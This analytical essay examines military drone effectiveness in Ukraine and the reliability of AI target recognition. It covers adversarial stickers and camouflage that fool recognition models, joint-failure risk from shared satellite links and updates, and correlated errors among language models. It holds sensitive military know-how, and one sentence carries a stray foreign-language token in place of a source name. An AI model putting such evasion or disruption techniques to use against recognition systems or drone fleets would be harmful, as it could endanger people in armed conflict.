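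### Hits, misses and losses in Ukraine

The best early figures from Ukraine are for drones used mostly to find targets. In November 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, published a study of the war's first five months based on data from Ukraine's general staff. Ukraine had lost about 90% of the drones it used. A small quadcopter survived about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six. About a third of missions succeeded.

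By 2025 most drone kills came from first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from the nose camera. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI credited small drones with 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. They also reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Those that hit an armoured vehicle usually failed to destroy it. If 20 to 40% arrive and fewer than half of those destroy the vehicle, fewer than one in five drones launched at armoured vehicles destroys its target, and fewer than one in ten in the worst sectors.

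Weapons that usually miss can still cause most of an enemy's losses if an army fires enough of them, as artillery has done for more than a century. The share of losses that drones cause therefore reflects how heavily Ukraine relies on them as well as how good they are. Ukraine was short of shells for much of the war, and with more shells its gunners would have hit some of the targets that drones hit.

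Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPV drones for Ukraine for about six months, published his team's record in War on the Rocks in 2025. In 43% of its sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions that commanders had requested but the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. Another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit most of the targets. He estimated that the team hit something no other weapon could have reached in fewer than 10% of missions.

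Jajcay's record is unusually valuable because he counted failures and explained which ones he had left out. But one team's record cannot represent a front more than 1,000 kilometres long, and equipment has changed since. His 43% does not really conflict with RUSI's 20 to 40%, because his headline figure covers the sorties his team chose to fly, while RUSI's range covers many units of mixed skill.

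Later official figures are larger but less informative. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that Ukrainian drones had made about 820,000 video-recorded hits in 2025 and accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed. These figures again omit the number of launches, and a drone that loses its link halfway leaves no hit to count. Video makes it harder to invent a hit, but Ukrainian units have good reason to upload their successes because confirmed hits earn them points they can exchange for equipment.

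In the war with Iran, the United States used the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that copies Iran's Shahed and costs $10,000 to $55,000. The Journal called it one of the most successful cheap attack weapons the United States has, but here too, 凤凰网 gives no count of launches or hits.

### Does AI guidance raise hits to 70 or 80%?

AI guidance steers an FPV drone through the last stretch of its flight by keeping the target that the pilot has marked in the middle of the picture. During this stretch, hills and buildings often block the radio link as the drone descends, and jamming from the target gets stronger as the drone approaches. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, the most widely repeated figure about AI in this war. She added that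 one or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine.

The second comparison follows from the first, so it isn't independent evidence. A drone that hits 10 to 20% of the time needs five to ten launches per hit on average, and one that hits 70 to 80% of the time needs fewer than one and a half. Bondar's study of Ukraine's programmes relied heavily on people inside them, who know the systems well but also want them to succeed. Nobody seems to have published a trial behind the percentages that gives the number of flights, the type of jammer or the distance at which pilots locked on.

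The biggest uncertainty is again the denominator, meaning which drones a success rate is calculated from. A successful attack requires a drone that takes off, reaches the area, finds the target and hits it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% take off, 70% of those reach the area and 80% of those find the target. Only about 50% of the drones get far enough to lock on. If pilots steering by hand hit the target with 35% of these, about 18% of all launches succeed, which is within Bondar's lower range. Perfect guidance after lock-on would raise this to about 50% at most.

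For 70 to 80% of all launches to hit, nearly every drone would have to survive until its pilot could lock on. That could happen with reliable drones, good weather and jammers that work only near the target. The higher figure seems more likely to count only drones that achieved a lock, or only favourable missions. If the lower figure counts every launch, part of the gain attributed to the software comes from excluding drones that never took off. The baseline also looks low. Jajcay's team hit with 43% of its sorties without such help, so even perfect guidance could not have quadrupled its hits.

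How much AI guidance helps depends on whether jamming breaks the drone's radio link, and where. Guidance helps most when the link fails in the last few hundred metres. It does nothing for a drone that loses its link five kilometres earlier, before the pilot has seen a target, unless the drone can also navigate and search alone. It adds little where there is no jamming and a good pilot can see the target all the way in. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming without AI, although the cable limits its range and can snag. The fair comparison for an AI-guided drone in 2026 may therefore be a fibre-optic drone, which neither of Bondar's figures describes.

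A small trial could confirm an effect as large as the one claimed. An army could fit the software to 40 drones, switch it on in a random half and record the result of every launch. If the true hit rates were 20% without the software and 75% with it, about four drones in the first group and 15 in the second would hit, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. Detecting a modest improvement, from 40% to 50%, would take about 400 flights in each group. Ukraine may well have run such a trial and kept the results secret, since they would help Russia too.

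Later evidence supports a weaker claim. Both armies use this guidance routinely, so it is probably of some use, but the defence ministry's tenfold rise cannot confirm more than that without the number of attempts. If a $150 module really quadrupled the hits of a drone that costs several hundred dollars, commanders should want it on almost every drone, yet only a small percentage seem to have it. Shortages, training and competition from fibre-optic drones could explain this, and so could a smaller effect. An assessor can reasonably assume that the guidance helps under local jamming, but should not plan on 70 to 80%.

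### Why good results transfer badly

Even a well-measured hit rate may not hold in another place or season. A recognition model learns from its training data, a large set of images with labels such as "tank" or "truck". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels, but it does not ensure that the model relies on the features a person would use. If most of the tanks in the images stand on grass and most of the trucks on roads, the model may rely partly on the grass. It would then score very well on similar images but could mistake a tank on a road for a truck.

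The US Air Force found an extreme case of this with an experimental program for detecting missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson explained in 2021 that the program had learned from images of a single missile taken at an angle. Its accuracy was only about 25% on another sensor's images, which showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program still reported 90% confidence, so an operator relying on that score would have had no warning of the errors.

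Weather can have a similar effect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, automatically finds and identifies objects in images and video. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Engineers can add snowy images to the training data, and Maven has had more than two years of work since, so these figures do not describe its present accuracy. They do show that a single average is a poor guide to how a system would perform in a winter war.

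An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the model fails. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, although a human sentry would surely have noticed a moving box.

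Simple camouflage of this kind requires no knowledge of the software, but an attacker who knows more about it can design a pattern to produce a particular mistake. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a recognition model misread it in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The attack may not work on another model, and mud or a different angle can spoil it. But an enemy who has recovered a working drone can try hundreds of patterns on it in a workshop before painting one on a tank.

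People also fail in snow and fall for decoys, so brittleness alone is not a reason to prefer a human gunner. But copies of one model, unlike human gunners, tend to make the same mistake when they look at the same scene. Testing a model on many images gives its average error rate but very little information about how many machines would be wrong at the same time.

### A new model every month

Frequent updates are the obvious remedy, but test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. When engineers retrain a model on snowy images, it may get worse at something it used to do well. Nobody can detect this by reading the code, because the model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers.

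A commercial language model's answers can change sharply between versions. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right about 98% of the time and the June version about 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, and that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". Neither version could really do the task. Their criticism is correct, but a procedure built on tests of the March version could still have failed when the June version replaced it.

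Putting a 1% upper bound on a model's failure rate takes about 300 trials without a failure. If the model changes every month, that means about ten trials a day for as long as the monthly changes continue. Any serious programme should rerun its old test images on each new version, which software can do within hours, but software cannot rerun flights in wind and heat against an opponent who reacts.

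Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 nonetheless calls for arrangements with vendors that let the Pentagon deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The rule covers general-purpose commercial models, such as those that help staff analyse intelligence or draft plans, but not the recognition software inside a drone. It does not forbid testing during the 30 days, but that is too short for the usual kind of operational test, which may take months to plan.

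A force that waits a year for a perfect test fights that year with an older model, whose faults also kill people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air defence program misses 20% of incoming drones. An update would cut this to 10%, but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that raises it to 60%. The expected miss rate after the update is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%, so on average the defenders do better by installing it untested. They do better still if they install it in one brigade first and watch for a few weeks, because most of the army then escapes the bad case. Hegseth made the general case for speed in a January speech, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That argument is weak if it relies only on the average, because a country can absorb a slightly higher miss rate for a year more easily than one night on which every battery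 misses 60% of drones.

If testing before deployment has to be short, somebody must watch the system afterwards. GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026, contains some evidence on whether this happens. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO asked ten of its components, such as the armed services and defense agencies, about one use each. In 2021 the department had adopted six "responsible AI" tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, workforce and the requirements that a system must meet. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main answers:

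| What GAO asked about | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some |
| Whether requirements matched the department's own tenets | Four said they did not |
| Whether monitoring would continue after deployment | Three did not know |

Six of the ten respondents had identified operational risks, which is not worrying in itself because every weapon carries some, and a team that has found them can work on them. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the other four said their offices had identified none. They may run harmless office software, or they may not have looked. The three who did not know about monitoring are a clearer problem, because a model that nobody watches can lose accuracy for months before anyone notices. The other seven said monitoring would continue, but some of the projects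 were still at an early stage, so this is a statement of intent.

KJZZ reports that the requirements of four projects were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements in those four projects matched them. The tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

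Ten cases out of 378 cannot show how common these gaps are, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued his strategy, so it cannot show what effect the push for speed has had. GAO asked officials about their procedures and did not measure whether the systems worked.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan by April. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council meant to share lessons between the department's components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council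 a charter and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI. This is true of testing and monitoring, which commanders need regardless of their views on ethics. The 30-day rule makes both more important, but the department has adopted it while leaving most posts in the responsible division empty.

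### Have drones changed war fundamentally?

Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues (2022) made the best-known academic case against a drone revolution in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They disputed the popular beliefs that drones favour the attacker, let weak states match strong ones and end close combat. They argued that air warfare has long been a competition between hiding and finding, in which aircraft survive by avoiding detection and defenders survive by staying hidden while they look for the aircraft. Drones face the same competition. Air defences can shoot them down, jammers can cut their links, and drones need help from other forces to be effective.

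Calcara and colleagues drew their evidence from Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian tanks and air defence systems. They blamed much of that damage on the defenders' outdated equipment and poor concealment.

The opening months in Ukraine fitted their theory well. The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone that had become famous in Nagorno-Karabakh, destroyed Russian vehicles and air defence systems in the first weeks. Once Russia had organised its air defences, Ukraine could rarely fly it near the front. RUSI's figures on quadcopters that lasted three flights are also consistent with the theory.

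The FPV drone is harder to reconcile with Calcara and colleagues' argument. It costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can lose most of its drones and still benefit from using them, and an air defence missile that costs a thousand times as much is a poor way to stop one. By 2025 soldiers on both sides could hardly drive a vehicle within ten kilometres of the front in daylight. Calcara and colleagues had studied mostly larger drones that flew in small numbers, and their article did not anticipate this.

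Two of their three conclusions have nevertheless held up. Drones have not favoured the attacker in Ukraine, where advances have been slow and brought heavy losses, and they have made it much harder to gather troops for an assault. Close combat has not ended either, and infantry still take and hold ground, though often in groups of two or three. The conclusion about weak states has held up less well. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used sea drones and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol. In an exercise in Germany in 2026, Ukrainian drone pilots defeated an American armoured brigade, according to the Journal's report. But that defeat is evidence about the brigade's preparation as much as about drones, and Russia has since built a large drone force of its own.

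Those who see a revolution can fairly answer that a weapon can change war without favouring the attacker, as the machine gun did. The war in Ukraine has brought a revolution if the word means that armies have to reorganise how they move, supply themselves and hide. Nobody has yet shown that the side with better drones wins without infantry, artillery or air defences, which is the other meaning of a revolution. The two camps often misunderstand each other because they have not agreed on which meaning they are using.

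The article's account of a competition between hiding and finding has held up better than its title. Jammers cut drones' radio links, and both sides responded with new frequencies, fibre-optic cable and AI guidance. Each response worked until the other side countered it, and cable has already made pilots easier to trace because it can lead back to their position. Even an accurately measured hit rate may therefore be a poor guide to the hit rate a year later.

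## Finding what the machines share and calculating joint failure

If tests find an average failure rate of 5% among 1,000 drones, the force might lose about 50 drones on every mission, or it might lose none on 19 missions and all 1,000 on the twentieth. A force can plan around steady losses, but it may lose a war if all its drones fail on a single mission. To tell which risk a force faces, an assessor has to find its shared dependencies, meaning the networks, models, suppliers, parts and command keys that many machines need at the same time.

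### Listing the dependencies

Nuclear safety engineers have worked on joint failure for decades, because four backup pumps are little better than one if a single fault can stop all four. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for groups of components with a high potential to fail together, which usually resemble each other in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The same search works for drones. The assessor follows one machine of each type through a mission, from its last software update to its return, and lists everything it needs from outside. Anything that appears on several lists is a shared dependency.

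The assessor then asks how many machines stop without it, for how long, and what replaces it. The answers vary from force to force, but typical ones look like this:

| Shared dependency | Which machines stop | For how long | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | Those with a remote pilot, or a duty to send video, beyond radio range | Minutes in an outage, months after a cut-off | Another satellite network, radio relays, cable |
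| Positioning signal | Those within a jammer's reach that navigate by satellite alone | As long as the jamming lasts | Cameras that compare the ground with stored images |
| Computing centre | Those that wait for it to plan routes or analyse images | Hours if the work can move elsewhere, months if not | A second centre, or computers in the field |
| Model version | All that run it and meet the same confusing scene | Until engineers correct and reinstall it | An earlier version or a different model |
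| Update channel | All that install a faulty update | Until crews restore each machine | An older version stored on board |
| Part | None at first, then those that need repair | Until another factory delivers | Stocks, or a redesign |

Weapons that depend on the same positioning signal can fail together even if none of them is defective. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that Russian jamming had reduced the share of GPS-guided Excalibur shells hitting their targets to less than 10%.

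A faulty update sent through a shared update channel can do damage that lasts long after the update is withdrawn. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart properly, and technicians spent days repairing them by hand. A brigade with 1,000 drones in dugouts would face the same problem with fewer technicians to make the repairs.

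Losing the supply of a shared part causes joint failure more slowly. Russia relies on Chinese jet engines to extend the range of its glide bombs, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). If China stopped selling the engines, the bombs already in Russian depots would fly as far as before, and the shortage would appear only when those ran out.

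A computing centre is an obvious target because it cannot move or hide and needs a great deal of power and cooling. If an enemy destroyed it, the commanders' planning software might stop at once, but drones carrying models trained there would fly the next day's missions as usual. Over the following months, those models would become outdated because nobody could retrain them. It makes sense to list each of the centre's services separately, since the force could operate for a different length of time without each one.

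The last column needs the most scrutiny, because a replacement may depend on the thing it replaces. Ukraine's forces use both Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Starshield, its military version. Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* explains that Starshield has its own terminals and stronger encryption but relies on the Starlink satellites as its backbone. An assessor who lists one as the main link and the other as the backup counts the same satellites twice.

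### An hour without Starlink

In August 2025 Starlink failed worldwide while the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports from internal Navy documents that the outage left about two dozen boats bobbing in the water and stopped operations for almost an hour. The Navy apparently had no working substitute for Starlink during the test.

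Losing an hour does little harm in a test. In a war with China, which these boats are meant for, two dozen motionless boats would be easy targets, and the enemy might destroy them in less than an hour.

The August outage was one of several problems. In April 2025, during Navy tests with uncrewed boats and flying drones, Starlink had trouble carrying enough data to control several machines at once. The Navy's safety report also found faults with the Silvus radios and a Viasat network system, so the obvious alternatives had problems too. In the weeks before the outage, connections dropped intermittently in another series of tests, and the cause was not immediately clear. A link that works for one boat may fail with twenty, so a trial has to use as many machines as the navy would send into battle.

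Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. The Pentagon's chief information officer said that the department uses several robust systems. Clark may well be right, since the Navy might have far fewer boats without Starlink. The network's size, around 10,000 satellites, also gives it real protection against an enemy who shoots at them, but not against a fault that affects the whole service, as happened in August.

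### The cut-off of Russian terminals

The second case lasted much longer and happened in a war. Russian units had been using smuggled Starlink terminals in Ukraine since at least 2024, and in late 2025 they began fitting them to drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres, but a Starlink terminal let its pilots hit moving vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. In January 2026 they attacked traffic on a main Ukrainian supply road.

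At Ukraine's request, SpaceX was blocking terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h by 31 January, and it then disconnected every terminal not on Ukraine's list of approved users. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives 5 February.

Russian military bloggers wrote of chaos and of command posts without video. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. The official figures at first seem to support this. According to The Insider's *No connection* (2026), Ukraine's general staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February, a fall of at least 40%.

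But the average for January and February was about 180 engagements a day. The day with 338 was exceptional, and the numbers afterwards were close to normal. There may have been a modest fall that the average doesn't show, because it includes days after the cut-off, but the 40% figure is not a sound estimate of the effect of losing Starlink. Also, if OSW's date is right, the number had already fallen three days before the signal stopped.

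Ukraine's gains on the ground need similar care, because part of them may have been a correction to the map. AFP's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026), which uses data from the Institute for the Study of War, counts 201 square kilometres regained from 11 to 15 February, nearly as much as Russia took in all of December. However, Ukraine and outside analysts had regarded only 72 of the 201 as under Russian control, and Moscow had merely claimed the other 129. The Insider mentions a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres. The spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command disputed reports of a major counter-offensive, and a soldier told Gwara Media that some of the settlements had been free for two months.

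Other things changed in the same weeks. Ukraine had moved large contingents to the south and began attacking there on 8 or 9 February. Some soldiers told BBC News that they noticed little difference, or that the weather and planned troop rotations might also have played a part. The block applied to the whole front, yet OSW reports that the Russians kept advancing southeast of Sloviansk and north of Pokrovsk in the first days after it began. AFP counts Russian advances on only one day, 9 February, so the basic record of Russian advances is uncertain.

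NATO officials nevertheless linked Ukraine's success directly to the cut-off. The Institute for the Study of War, more cautiously, said the counterattacks were "likely leveraging" it. A reasonable reading is that losing Starlink weakened Russian units everywhere, and that Ukraine gained ground where it also had fresh troops ready to attack. Measuring the contribution of each would require comparing Russian units that had relied heavily on Starlink with neighbouring units that had not, before and after the cut-off, and only Russia has the records to do that.

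The evidence is better for a narrower effect. Long-range attacks on moving vehicles declined when the link was lost, because pilots needed it to see the road. Rubikon, the Russian drone unit that had published the January strikes, stopped giving detailed locations after 4 February, and The Insider found no new videos of its strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear. Rubikon may have had other reasons for publishing less, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones had disappeared from the area behind the front.

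Within days, Russia recovered part of what it had lost. OSW cites an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister as saying that by 9 February Russia was sending many terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front and guiding more drones through mesh networks. Troops also went back to radios, cables and field telephones. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces in the Zaporizhzhia direction launched fewer FPV drones and more glide bombs.

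Most of the substitutes were worse. The Yamal satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal, and wind or snow can knock the bulky dishes out of alignment. A Ukrainian expert told The Insider that the dishes often reveal the position of a command post, and another, quoted in RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback*, said their fixed orientation gives the position away. Ukrainian activists exploited the hurry to reconnect by offering fake registration services, and collected the details of 2,425 Russian terminals. Artillery and drones then attacked many of those near the front.

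Russia replaced Starlink for text and voice messages within days, but after nine months it still had no full substitute for piloting drones far behind the front. A Ukrainian drone commander had expected it to need about six months to find a proper alternative. In November, Reuters' *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* reported that Russia had launched 32 satellites of its new Rassvet network and was using them over Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *Russia developing new satellite communications system for military use, HUR says* reported that 30 of them work and that they provide coverage for no more than 40 minutes at a time. Both articles rely on Ukrainian military intelligence.

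### The same setting against Ukraine

On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's drones began to lose their Starshield links when they flew faster than 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The limit ended on 24 October but was back in November, and by the end of that month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Elon Musk and the US government each attribute such decisions to the other.

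This case is useful because the speed limit stopped only some of the force's machines. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that it was barely noticed by ground units with stationary terminals or by FPV pilots, whose radio links reach about 15 kilometres. It mainly affected strike drones with a range of 50 to 200 kilometres and the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

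These were probably a very small share of the ten million drones that Ukraine planned to build in 2026. But the strike drones had been wrecking Russian supply lines all summer, and the interceptors helped to protect the power grid. An assessor who counts only the machines that stop would rate the loss as minor. The list therefore has to record which job stops with the machines and whether other machines can do it. The interceptor crews could fall back on older radio links, but commanders cancelled some of the strikes.

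### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model turns such a list into a rough calculation. Each machine fails on a given mission with probability q. The model assigns a fraction β of that risk to a cause common to all the machines, and the rest to faults of each machine's own:

- the chance that the shared cause stops every machine is β × q
- the chance that a machine fails for its own reasons is (1 − β) × q

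PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual for reliability engineers, calls the beta factor model the most basic of its kind because it assumes that the whole group fails when the shared cause occurs.

If each of 1,000 drones has a 5% risk of failure per mission and the failures are all independent, about 50 drones fail each time, and the number almost never exceeds 75. If β is 0.2, an invented value, the shared cause has a 0.2 × 5% = 1% chance of stopping all 1,000 drones on any one mission. On the other missions about 40 drones fail independently, so the average over many missions is still about 50. The chance of at least one total failure in 30 missions is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

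| β | Failures on an ordinary mission | Chance of losing all on one mission | Chance of losing all at least once in 30 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2.5% | 53% |

The force with the highest β looks the most reliable on an ordinary day, when it has half as many failures as the fully independent force. Its commander may conclude that the drones are very reliable.

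A long record of flights is little help in estimating the risk of a shared failure. Thirty missions with 1,000 drones each add up to 30,000 flights but only 30 trials of the shared cause. A force with a 1% risk of shared failure per mission has a 74% chance of completing all 30 without one. The n in the 3/n rule should therefore be the number of missions, not flights.

Reactor engineers can estimate β from records of how similar components have failed. Armies have few such records for drones, so an assessor may do better to estimate the shared risk by adding up the risks from each listed dependency. In the example, the 1% might be 0.5% for losing the link, 0.3% for a bad update and 0.2% for a scene that causes model errors. These are guesses too, but people who know the system can debate each one separately.

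Suppose the army splits the force into two software families of 500 drones, each with the same 5% risk and the same β, and that the families fail independently. The chance of losing everything to shared causes on one mission falls from 1% to 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. The chance of losing at least half rises from 1% to about 2%, because either family can now fail. Over 30 missions, the chance of at least one total loss falls from 26% to 0.3%, while the chance of losing at least half the force at least once rises from 26% to 45%.

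Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how many drones the mission needs. If 400 are enough, the surviving family can usually do the job alone, so the split greatly reduces the risk of failure. If the mission needs 600, losing either family means failure, so the split doubles the risk. To be safe with two families, the army would have to buy about 650 of each, or 1,300 drones instead of 1,000.

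The model assumes that a shared cause stops every machine or none, but the October speed limit stopped only the fast drones. It also gives an hour's outage and a nine-month cut-off the same weight. Its most serious weakness is that it treats the shared cause as random. That is reasonable for a pump in a reactor, but an enemy who finds a flaw in the drones' software will save it for the battle that matters most. A 1% average risk per mission could then mean no risk for 99 missions and near-certain failure on the hundredth. For deliberate attacks, the assessor should ask how much of the force would survive if the shared cause struck on the worst possible day, regardless of how likely that is.

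### Do different programs fail differently?

The 0.01% for two families holds only if they are truly independent. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

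*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version then ran one million test cases.

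Six of the versions never failed, and the others gave the right answer in more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers who use the method must allow for such dependent errors when they calculate its reliability.

Separate teams can fail together without copying each other. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and programmers tend to go wrong on them even if they make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that programmers with the same training, programming language or reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. The specification can also be wrong. The Patriot's designers had prepared for a slower missile than Iraq's Al-Hussein, and a second company working from the same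 intelligence would probably have done the same.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, which used students and a single small problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The reply describes the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The result therefore does not show how strongly failures are linked in other programs, or that extra versions are useless. Les Hatton, a British software researcher, later argued that using several versions can usefully improve reliability even when their failures are not independent.

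### AI models that make the same mistakes

Recent studies suggest that language models differ no more than the students did, even though rival companies train them with different methods and keep the details secret.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models, in pairs, on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the actual agreement was often much higher. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. An army that buys the two best models may therefore get two that fail together unusually often.

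Voting among models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On the questions they missed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, since nobody knows beforehand which model will be best and the weaker ones lower the vote's accuracy. But if the models' errors had been independent, a vote of 15 fairly accurate models should have done much better.

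AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions have an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A general would learn little more by asking all three models whether an enemy will attack than by asking one.

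The closest successor to the 1986 experiment is *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models differed more in their failures than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

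None of these studies examined a recognition model in a drone. Images of tanks differ from legal questions, and a heat-sensing camera and a radar may fail in different conditions. Still, the likely causes of shared errors apply to weapons too. Suppliers may start from the same public models, train on the same footage from Ukraine and pay the same contractors to label it. It is safer to assume that their models share errors until a test shows otherwise.

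### What this means for buying from several suppliers

The army can run such a test without seeing the suppliers' secrets. It shows the same 1,000 images to both models and counts the ones that both get wrong. Suppose, for example, that each model gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both get about 10 of the same images wrong. If the count is 60 instead, the second model fails on 60% of the images that the first gets wrong, and a force that uses both is much less diverse than it would seem from its two contracts. The images should include snow, decoys and anything else an enemy might exploit, because two models that rarely fail together on easy images may often do so on hard ones.

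Even a small overlap between families makes losing everything much more likely. In the earlier example of two families of 500 drones, suppose a tenth of each family's 1% shared risk comes from something both use, such as a satellite network. That alone creates a 0.1% chance per mission of losing every drone. Adding the small chance that both families fail separately brings the total to about 0.11%, which is eleven times the risk with independent families but about a ninth of the risk with a single family.

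A second supplier is therefore worth having even if it is far from independent of the first, but an assessor should not multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail. The number of suppliers is a poor measure of diversity. Two firms that buy the same computer module, use the same satellites and train on the same images may give an army less protection than one firm that builds two different systems. But if that one firm refused to serve the army or went bankrupt, both systems would suffer.

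### How far onboard autonomy removes the need for a link

The surest way to protect a machine against the loss of a link is to build it to work without one. Switching off a satellite service could not stop a drone like Russia's V2U, which has no link to an operator. If onboard software could do everything a remote pilot does, the first row of the dependency table could be deleted.

How close a force can get depends on the job. Drones have been able to attack power stations without a pilot for years, because the building does not move and the drone only has to navigate. Finding a fuel truck on a busy road 100 kilometres away is much harder, because the software has to search, tell the truck from a bus and decide when to attack. After the February cut-off, one Russian military blogger expected drones to have more trouble hitting moving targets but to keep attacking energy and industrial sites.

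A link is nearly essential for reconnaissance. A scout drone that cannot send back what it sees has to return with the recording, and by then the enemy may have moved. Commanders may also want contact for other reasons, such as calling off an attack when a ceasefire begins. The Navy's boats were part of its autonomous drone programme, yet losing contact with them still halted operations.

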